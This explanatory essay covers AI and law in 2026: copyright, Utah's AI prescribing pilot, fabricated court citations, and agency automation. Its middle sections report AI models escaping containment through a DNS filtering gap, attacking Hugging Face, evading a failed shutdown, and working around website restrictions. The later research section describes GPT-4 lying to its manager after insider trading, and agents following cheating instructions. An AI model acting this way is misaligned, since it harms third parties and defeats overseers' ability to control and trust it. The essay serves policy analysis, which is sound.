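Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated copies, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. Copyright law lets a court award up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so the company could in theory have owed $72 billion. Few companies would risk a jury trial with that much at stake, even with a good defence. Parents like Garcia have no fixed sum to claim and must prove that a chatbot caused the harm.

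The settlement paid authors for past piracy, but it kept higher courts from reviewing Alsup's ruling that training was lawful. Authors whose books a company had bought legally still did not know whether they could refuse to let it train on them.

### Utah tests a prescriber

Utah has made exceptions to a licensing rule. A 2024 law lets the state's AI office suspend specified rules for a company that agrees to conditions, and the state has used it to pilot the kind of AI prescribing discussed earlier. One company's AI may renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. In a second pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments.

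Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), describes how physicians' review loosens as the number of patients grows:

| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the AI's decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

This is layering, because the law that reserves prescribing for licensed professionals stays in force and the state adds a narrow exception. The first 100 patients also serve as a test, since physicians can record how often they would have chosen differently and errors should not reach patients. After that, physicians can still correct a mistake but may be too late to prevent it. In the earlier hypothetical, a clinic's growing workload turned the physician's approval into a formality without any announcement.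 Utah has reduced review openly and at stated points, so critics can object beforehand.

The number of patients reviewed is too small to detect rare harms. If physicians found no serious errors in 100 patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. An error that seriously harmed one patient in a thousand would have about a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500. This schedule may be acceptable for acne creams but would be reckless for drugs where a mistake can kill. A state that copied Utah's method should set the number of reviewed patients by how badly the drug could hurt someone, and decide beforehand what error rate would end the trial.

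People already get advice about dangerous drugs from AI systems that no state has tested. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their claim that the chatbot was in effect practising medicine without a licence. If their account is correct, a general-purpose chatbot gave this advice with no physician involved, at a time when Utah's physicians were checking prescriptions for skin cream, which carry far less risk.

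### Courts with more to read

AI also adds to the courts' work. Language models sometimes invent realistic cases, which people then cite to judges. Legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, had passed 1,000 entries worldwide by spring 2026. He includes a case only if a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. The count therefore leaves out unnoticed fake citations, and it may be rising partly because judges have learned to look for them.

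When court filings have contained material invented by AI, judges have mostly used their existing powers to punish misconduct. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. In 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 after finding that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. The High Court in London warned the same year that lawyers who cited invented cases could face contempt proceedings. Such penalties work less well against people who represent themselves, who have no licence to lose and may not know how to check a citation. Two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, made the same mistake as these lawyers. They withdrew orders in 2025 and later acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft them.

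A large volume of plausible filings may be a bigger problem than fake ones. A hypothetical judge with 1,800 working hours a year can decide 900 motions at two hours each. If AI makes motions easier to write and the number rises to 1,200, the judge falls behind by 300 motions a year, or four months' work. Everyone then waits longer, including people with strong cases, which is the kind of delay Bingham warned against.

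Some of those extra filings would come from people who previously had no way to defend themselves. NBC News reported in 2025 that Lynn White, a tenant in California, used chatbots to help her overturn an eviction. A court that banned AI to save time would shut out people like her. Courts would do better to require everyone to confirm that the cases they cite exist, which clerks can check with software. Judges could also use AI to work faster, but Hartzog and Silbey's worry about reasons that nobody relied on would then apply to their judgments.

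### What courts can and cannot do about AI

Courts can act without a new statute, so lawmakers who want to protect AI companies cannot prevent a ruling by blocking a bill in Congress. Conway's ruling came seven months after Garcia sued, while the EU's AI Act entered into force 39 months after the Commission proposed it. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over internal documents that no disclosure law covers.

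A judge can act within days in an emergency. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. At a hearing the next week, a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep the account locked until May and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

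That case was unusual because the victim knew of the danger beforehand. Most of the others began after somebody had died. Courts take them one dispute at a time, and even a single tragedy can become two cases. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a state court is considering the mother's death and a federal court the son's. OpenAI asked the federal judge to pause or dismiss the son's case because it was too similar to the mother's, but the judge refused, according to Courthouse News. Defendants can also settle the cases most likely to set a precedent against them, as Google and Character.AI did.

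A plaintiff also needs someone to sue. OpenAI has an address and a lot of money, but the operator of an anonymous AI agent running on rented computers may have neither. Some of the harms that matter most for democracy have no obvious plaintiff. If ministers slowly lost the ability to check their software's recommendations, no single citizen could show a personal injury, and American federal courts would normally refuse to hear the case. Courts are therefore better placed to protect people from dangerous products than to protect the public from losing influence.

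### Agencies that run on AI

Agencies can change a policy by the way they automate it. In *AI drifting and converting emergency policies*, Gualdi and Ong (2025) studied how Peru's government used SISFOH, a national system that classifies households by how poor they are, to decide who should receive emergency payments during the COVID-19 pandemic. They concluded that the system caused drift by making the policy harder to change formally, and conversion by redirecting it towards different ends.

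A taxi driver, for example, might have earned a decent living until the lockdown stopped him working. The system would refuse him because an old record still classes his household as comfortable. If enough families are in his position, a payment meant for people impoverished by the lockdown would go instead to people who were already poor, without any minister having decided on the change.

The study covers one system in one country, so it can't show how common the problem is. SISFOH is also much simpler than a modern language model. An out-of-date paper list would have excluded the taxi driver too, and automation makes such errors worse mainly when it removes a local official who would have recognised that someone like him needed help.

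Safeguards on government AI can also create a danger. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) notes that because a language model's output is uncertain, an agency can't lawfully rely on it without written criteria, fixed thresholds and records. These determine which decisions pass review and which the system flags. Peterson calls the boundary between them the "alignment surface". It helps an honest government stay within the law, but the next government inherits it and can learn which decisions will pass review.

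Suppose an agency's system flags any plan that gives one group of companies more than twice its normal share of inspections. A new president who wants to punish critical newspapers can have officials submit plans until one passes, perhaps with 1.9 times the normal share and a well-written reason for each visit. The inspections would then be fully documented, even though their purpose was political retaliation.

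An older agency could not have done this without many inspectors' help. If each participant independently had a 1% chance of exposing the plan, it would have a 13% chance of staying secret with 200 participants and a 95% chance with five. These figures are invented, but they show why replacing staff can matter more than replacing rules.

In Peterson's formal model, lawmakers set safeguards, agencies then adopt AI under pressure to save money, and finally a new executive arrives who may be democratic or autocratic. Once the safeguards deter blatant abuses, making the system both easier to audit and more standardised can raise the overall risk, because an autocrat can learn its limits more easily. Agencies may also be unable to scale back their use of AI enough to be safe again after the pressure to save money has passed.

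The model shows that this could happen, but not how often it does. Peterson accepts that a clever minister can exploit some procedures in human bureaucracies too. The argument is still a useful correction to the idea that more auditing is always safer. Agencies could limit how many times officials can resubmit a rejected plan. They could also send an outside inspector a record of every attempt, since nineteen rejected versions of an inspection plan would reveal far more about the president's aim than the one that passed.

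### If AI agents make and enforce the law

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) considers what would happen if AI agents outperformed people at most mental work. They would have to obey the law in practice, even without being legal persons, and would use contracts and courts to get things done. They would also write, interpret and enforce rules. There are already early examples of this. A Brazilian city passed a law in 2023 that ChatGPT had drafted, and some American judges have used AI for research and drafting.

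One danger is that a few models would do most of the drafting, judging and reviewing. If three independent reviewers each miss one error in ten, all three will miss only one error in a thousand. But if the drafter, the judge and the appeal court all rely on the same model, they may miss the same errors, and the appeal could add almost no protection. An AI agent might also help write the rules that govern it. Kolt imagines one that relaxes cryptocurrency regulations because they interfere with its own transactions.

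New rules could also arrive too quickly for people to know what the law is, or rest on reasoning that nobody can follow. They might require precautions that only a machine could take. Kolt argues that rules that adapt in real time and differ from person to person would hardly be law, because people could not know them in advance.

AI could also make it possible to detect and punish every offence, which could be harmful when the laws are bad. With perfect enforcement, English serfdom and the wage limits of 1351 might have lasted much longer. Kolt warns that people could be punished before they had a chance to challenge an unjust law in court. Companies or governments that controlled the enforcing agents could choose which laws to enforce and against whom.

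Kolt's preferred remedy is legal alignment, or designing AI agents to follow the law. Threatening agents with penalties may not work, since it is unclear whether they would care about losing money or being switched off. Designers could try to make agents treat the law as binding for its own sake, but tests might not reveal whether they had succeeded, because agents can often tell when they are being tested and may then behave differently. The remedy also becomes circular once agents write the law, because an agent could then fully obey rules it had helped to choose.

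Some scholars would give AI agents legal rights so that they could trade and settle disputes peacefully. Kolt compares this with the legal recognition of companies, which then used their power to shape the law in their favour. The comparison is also somewhat reassuring, because courts have had centuries of practice with organisations far more powerful than any individual. But companies have always consisted of people whom a judge can question or imprison. If an AI agent makes a decision that no person approved, a court may have nobody to hold responsible. Legislatures should therefore name an official responsible for each agent's actions before letting it exercise public power.

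## How companies and governments responded to urgent AI risks in 2026

Statutes and lawsuits usually take months or years, but in 2026 several AI risks needed a response within weeks or even hours. In nearly every case, the company that had built the system decided what to do. Each case is a small test of fast response. The important details are what prompted the response, how long it took, who had the authority to act, and whether a public body could have forced the company to act if it had refused.

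### Anthropic holds back a model

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own products before attackers had similar tools. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among these organisations.

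The head start lasted nine weeks, until Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. That month *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Some caution was therefore justified, even if Anthropic also benefited from the publicity.

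No US agency could have ordered Anthropic to withhold the model or decided who got access to it. The European Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's duties for such models. A public body giving out such an advantage would normally have to explain its choices, and anyone it refused could challenge them. Anthropic did not have to explain its choices to a hospital or water company that wanted access, although such organizations benefited indirectly whenever Microsoft or Apple fixed a flaw in software they used.

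### OpenAI pauses twice

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026).

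OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites both developments. By then the company had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. Liu (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, that part of the work had already resumed while the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI also began to extend its monitoring, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. It estimated that this would take about 20% of the computing power it monitored. OpenAI had released Astra by 11 September.

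TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes another escape, on 20 September. A research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot about a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

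OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). By November a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. This is a useful improvement, but the 35 seconds don't include any delay before the order arrives, and in September the automatic order had no effect.

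A judge could in principle order a company to halt a dangerous run, but somebody would first have to know about the run and bring a case. In September they would have had less than three hours to do so. Afterwards, outsiders still had to rely on OpenAI's account of what had gone wrong and whether the company had fixed it. Liu reports that some observers of the August pause suspected that a company could use safety as an excuse for a disappointing training run. OpenAI also had financial reasons to resume quickly, since its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in one quarter.

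The best time to act may have been much earlier. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### Public bodies that learned late

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes actions Claude took on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

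In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). In Australia, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a government portal for health insurance statistics in June, and the authorities heard about it only in September, TechSpot reports. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

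California's law on advanced models requires developers to report certain serious incidents, but a false tip that hurt nobody probably isn't one. The police could investigate the tip, but they would have to suspect that it came from an AI company's test. Anthropic could cut off internet access with a single decision once it knew about the problem, so most of the delay was in noticing the problem and telling anyone about it.

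### Slowing down by choice

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. No incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) also reports, in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to work such as alignment.

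Amodei called Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the pause and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of the 42 days. The effect is probably this small largely because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and its rivals did not stop.

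The estimate measures only the time gained from the delay. The six weeks could be worth far more than three days if Anthropic uses them to prevent someone from stealing its next model.

The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but that the company has not specified the threshold or how developers would pass the check.

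One measure OpenAI suggested is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The geometric mean is 1/4, so its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. If that training improved models' hacking but not their text prediction, a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became more dangerous.

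Neither company can bind the others. Altman had already raised with staff the idea of a joint pause in September, but Siddiqui (2026) thought rivals might find it hard to agree, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Competitors who agree to slow down also risk breaking competition law. According to TechSpot, Altman's support for Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown had helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law or require a slowdown itself.

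### Secrets about encryption

On 2 December three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice the same day the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Bitcoin plunged that week and even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was.

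Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had "promptly" told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They also said that the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected, and that they planned to finish switching to them in the first half of 2027. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They also withheld the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they acted.

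Security researchers often keep a flaw secret until others have had time to protect themselves, and publishing the methods could have helped criminals. But US law does not generally require a company to report a mathematical weakness to anyone. The government received this warning because two companies chose to give it. The Rupture Brief raises the concern that knowledge of where encryption fails is becoming the private property of two AI companies and the officials they consult.

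### The responses compared

| Response | Trigger | Time to act | Who decided | Could a public body have compelled it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April | Hacking ability | Before general release | Anthropic | No |
| OpenAI's first pause, August | Hugging Face attack in July; doubts about Astra | Weeks | OpenAI | No US regulator could |
| OpenAI's second pause, September | A model reached the internet | Under three hours to stop the run | OpenAI | Only a court, if someone had known and sued in time |
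| Anthropic suspends internet access in evaluations, announced in October | Unintended actions on real websites | Two months to detect and report the false tip | Anthropic | Police could investigate once they knew |
| Anthropic delays training, announced in November | No incident; higher safety standards | Before training began | Anthropic | No US law provides for it |
| OpenAI leaders propose capability limits, November | Concern about AI outpacing safeguards | No limits agreed yet | All developers would have to agree | Only under a new law |
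| Disclosure of encryption weaknesses, December | Discoveries by unreleased models | Companies withheld the dates | Anthropic and OpenAI, in consultation with officials | No general duty to report |

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model in the EU. That power is of little use when the danger arises inside an American laboratory before a model goes on sale.

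### What governments did themselves

According to Liu, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in early August that new models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine cybersecurity test, and that some of this behaviour might have been deceptive. But the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rely on developers' cooperation to test models before release, and neither can block a release.

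Mythos led the Trump administration to consider government oversight of models before release, according to Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos* (2026). In September the administration chose a lighter measure, a one-page accord. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it when President Trump hosted technology leaders at the White House, nine days after OpenAI's model got out. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu reports that Trump described it as "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

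Trump also signed an executive order that day making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force to lead federal work on AI (Clark, 2026, *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord*). When the encryption weaknesses became public, the force's chair, intelligence director Jay Clayton, reminded the companies of their commitments under the accord, which gave officials no penalty to impose.

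Congress had stronger powers to investigate. The Hugging Face attack led to a Senate investigation, and a Senate committee can subpoena documents and witnesses. It can expose a failure but cannot order a company to stop training AI models.

### A fight over military use

The government was much more forceful when it wanted fewer limits on AI. Anthropic did not allow the US military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Department of Defense wanted permission for every lawful use. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy could use to sabotage American systems. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

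Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order and the label. She found that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 8 April, the day after Anthropic announced Mythos, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second label, based on a different law, while it considered the case.

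These rulings were preliminary and mixed. Still, a court restrained the president 17 days after Anthropic asked it to, and the company could enforce a right against the government, at least for a time. A small supplier that depended on one big customer might have given in.

The dispute also exposes a weakness in the coup report's suggestion that suppliers' terms of service could restrain a leader. Even if a government cannot rewrite those terms, it can punish a supplier that insists on them and buy from a rival. A statute banning mass surveillance with AI would protect citizens better, because it would bind the government no matter who supplied the software.

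### A first draft of law, or a substitute for it

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. If he is right that institutions are this slow, company rules could apply until legislatures act. Companies would try out safeguards, and legislators would make the successful ones compulsory. In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, the company rules would be a layer that is added quickly and later written into law.

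The companies say they want this. In its paper on democratic governance, OpenAI urges governments to require basic safeguards now and strengthen them as they learn. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles that Amodei proposed for legislation:

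- risk assessments;
- testing and audits;
- outside evaluators inside the companies, with access like an employee's;
- a speed limit on AI that improves itself;
- pacing the development of the most advanced models.

California now requires large developers to publish the kind of safety policies that some companies first adopted voluntarily. A similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027.

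The other reading is that public institutions have already lost decisive authority. During 2026 companies decided which risks were serious, when to stop and restart, and what the public could know. Officials often depended on them for the facts. The White House Accord formalised this arrangement, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Voters cannot remove a company's executives, and a company can drop a voluntary rule as quickly as it adopted it.

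This second reading describes 2026 well, but it goes too far if it means governments have lost the power to act. The fight over military use showed that the US government could still threaten a leading AI company's business, and that a court could still restrain the government. The administration had power over the companies but chose not to use it to impose safety rules.

Each company also had authority over only its own models, which is one reason a six-week delay by Anthropic may gain only a few days. No company or public body could slow all the leading developers at once. American legislators could create that authority within the United States, but they would need agreements with other countries to extend it further.

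Public institutions have fallen behind more in what they know than in what they have the legal power to do. They cannot regulate a training run they don't know about, or judge a pause without seeing the evidence behind it. Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside the companies could correct much of this if the evaluators reported to a public body. If they reported only to the company, officials would still learn of problems only when the company chose to tell them.

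### Why near misses prove little

None of these events killed anyone, as far as the public knows, and the companies responded to each one. Those responses don't show that the companies could handle a disaster. Foam repeatedly broke off NASA's space shuttles during launch without destroying one, and managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. In 2003, foam damaged the shuttle Columbia's wing, and seven astronauts died. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people who learned of near misses tended to make riskier choices afterwards, because they took good luck as a sign of safety.

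The model that got out in September was trying to answer a research question, and nothing suggests that it resisted the shutdown. It did little harm in two and a half hours. In the same time, a model copying itself to other computers or attacking a power grid could do lasting damage, perhaps while hiding from the people trying to stop it.

Restraint also required fairly little sacrifice. The two pauses lasted about two weeks or less, and Anthropic's training delay was due to last at least six weeks. Nobody knows whether a company would stop for a year while its rivals continued. In all these cases, the company's leaders were also willing to act, so no regulator had to overrule them and no court had to enforce a shutdown. Their willingness to stop would offer no protection if the danger came from the executives themselves, or from a president using their systems.

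The known cases may not be typical either. Suppose AI systems cause 100 accidents and 100 incidents that they conceal. If monitors catch 90 of the accidents but only 10 of the concealed incidents, concealed incidents will make up a tenth of the known cases, although they are half of the total.

Failures in mild cases are more informative than successes. An automatic shutdown that fails when the model isn't resisting is unlikely to stop a model that is. A company that needs two months to notice a false tip to the police could easily miss something a capable system was trying to hide.

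## Experiments, surveys and forecasts

No experiment tests whether democratic and legal institutions will withstand transformative AI, because researchers cannot give it to some democracies and withhold it from others. They can test only parts of the question, such as whether legislators treat machine-written mail differently or whether an AI system will break rules for its user. Surveys and forecasts come closer to addressing the whole question, but most of the experts who contribute to them study computers rather than governments.

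### AI-written letters and public comments

In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether American state legislators would answer letters that a machine had written. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control, policing and taxes. Kreps and Kriner gave twelve of these to GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, and had it write more. The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* puts the total at 32,000 emails to over 7,000 legislators, half from the students and half from GPT-3. (ChatGPT, which the headline names, did not exist yet.)

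Legislators answered letters written by GPT-3 and letters written by students at nearly the same rate. Kreps and Kriner, writing for Brookings, a think tank, report that the rate for GPT-3 was two percentage points lower overall, or roughly 320 fewer replies to about 16,000 letters of each kind. On three of the six issues there was no gap. A person who finished a letter every ten minutes would need some 2,700 hours to write 16,000, more than a year of full-time work.

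A reply is a weak sign of influence, since an aide can send a standard answer without telling the legislator anything. But legislators have long treated a large volume of mail as evidence that voters care, partly because letters take effort to write. Once that effort disappears, legislators learn less from a petition even though the right to petition hasn't changed, which is a case of drift.

US agencies have a similar problem, because they must invite public comments on most new regulations and respond to the significant ones. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an even older model to send 1,001 comments to a federal website about a planned change to Idaho's Medicaid (public health insurance) programme. They made up more than half of the total, and people who read a sample did no better than chance at picking them out. The law gives some protection because comments are not votes,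 so a thousand versions of one argument should count no more than one good statement of it. However, somebody still has to read them.

A later study, *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) by Weixin Liang and colleagues, estimated that by late 2024 AI had helped to write about 18% of the text in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Use was slightly higher in areas where fewer people had a degree. Many of these messages therefore probably came from real people with genuine complaints, some of whom might not have written without help. An agency could protect them by checking that each sender exists and disregarding whether AI helped write the message.

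### AI as a mediator

AI might help opposing groups agree on a reform sooner than American employers and unions agreed on workers' compensation. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system to help people who disagree find common ground, and tested it with 5,734 participants (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One model drafted several group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system presented the draft that did best across all the predicted rankings. The members criticised it, and the system wrote a revised version. In other rounds a human mediator wrote the statement, so the members could compare the two.

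Members preferred the AI's statement in 56% of cases, according to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. They found it clearer and better at presenting the majority's position, but the two kinds of statement did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority's. Disagreement fell in groups that used the AI mediator but not in groups that talked without a mediator. The team found the same pattern in a citizens' assembly whose members reflected the British population.

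A 56% preference is modest, and the human mediators were other participants rather than professionals. Scale is the larger advantage, because software can serve a thousand groups at once and good human mediators are scarce. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation, which a well-worded statement cannot create. People who have argued face to face may keep an agreement partly because they have come to trust each other.

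The participants also had nothing to lose by exchanging opinions about public questions, whereas the employers and unions who agreed on workers' compensation were dividing money. Whoever trains the mediator could also make it slightly favor one side's wording, and members who see only the finished statement would struggle to notice.

Public bodies have since tried AI in real consultations. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed and voted on ideas for the area's future, and software from Google's Jigsaw unit sorted the results. The turnout was impressive for a local consultation, but the project had no comparison group and local officials were free to ignore the results, so it can't show whether AI made government more responsive.

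### Whether AI systems break rules for their users

A leader who wants to seize power with AI needs systems that will carry out unlawful orders. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested something similar in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), which reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people. In some of them, an agent reported die rolls or taxable income for someone else, and a false report paid better than a true one. When the instructions called for outright cheating, most of the AI agents obeyed, compared with fewer than half of the human agents.

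The models' built-in safeguards seldom prevented the cheating. An explicit ban on cheating in that task worked best, but it had to appear in the user's own instructions, and a dishonest user would leave it out.

AI systems have also broken the law in tests without being told to. Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, had GPT-4 trade shares for an imaginary firm. GPT-4 had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. But the firm was under pressure to make money, and a simulated coworker passed on a tip about a secret merger. GPT-4 used the tip in about three-quarters of the runs and then usually gave its manager a false reason for the trade.

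These were games and simulations with models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models may behave better, but they are not yet reliable, since Claude was still working around restrictions on real websites in 2026. Even high reliability may not be enough. If an agent refused an unlawful order 99 times out of 100, and each attempt were independent, an official who rephrased the order 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting the agent to comply at least once.

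*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) points out that most existing evaluations measure how well an AI system can do legal work, such as finding a precedent, and few measure whether it obeys the law while doing something else. Existing compliance tests are mostly narrow, covering for example the EU's data protection rules. Until somebody runs broad tests on current models, nobody can say how often an AI system in a ministry would refuse an illegal order.

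### Designing AI to follow the law

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, proposes that developers build AI agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, even when their users order them to. The paper warns of "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their users and will commit crimes on request. Like the loyal systems in the coup report, henchmen would let their users act without having to win over human accomplices. The proposal would place legal duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights, and would let governments use agents in sensitive roles only if the agents follow the law.

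Kolt and colleagues, including O'Keefe, widen this idea into the field of legal alignment, which Kolt also recommends in *Superintelligence and Law*. Most directly, an AI system would obey the rules that bind a person in its place. A system that writes advertisements would avoid fraud even if the law on fraud does not technically cover software. AI could also use judges' methods for interpreting unclear rules. Suppose a user asks an AI system to identify the owners of anonymous social media accounts, and its developer has instructed it only to "respect privacy". The system could consider how similar cases were decided and the purpose of the instruction. Finally, developers could copy legal relationships that already deal with trust. An employee who acts for a company must stay within the authority it has granted and sometimes ask before going further. An AI assistant with access to a bank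 account could work the same way.

Agents built to follow current law could help institutions adapt, because their behavior would change when the law did. If a legislature banned a practice, the agents would stop doing it without anyone having to renegotiate each company's policies. The legislature would then have some of the control over models' behavior that companies alone had in 2026. A company would still have to keep its systems up to date and settle whose law applies when the developer is in California, the server in Ireland and the user in Brazil.

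AI systems might also learn to obey the words of a law while defeating its purpose. Kolt and colleagues warn of "legal zero-days", unnoticed flaws in a legal framework, named by analogy with unknown flaws in software. Corporations needed years of litigation to exploit such a flaw in the Sherman Act and turn it against unions. An AI system that searched every statute for similar flaws might find many in a week.

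### When the law itself is bad

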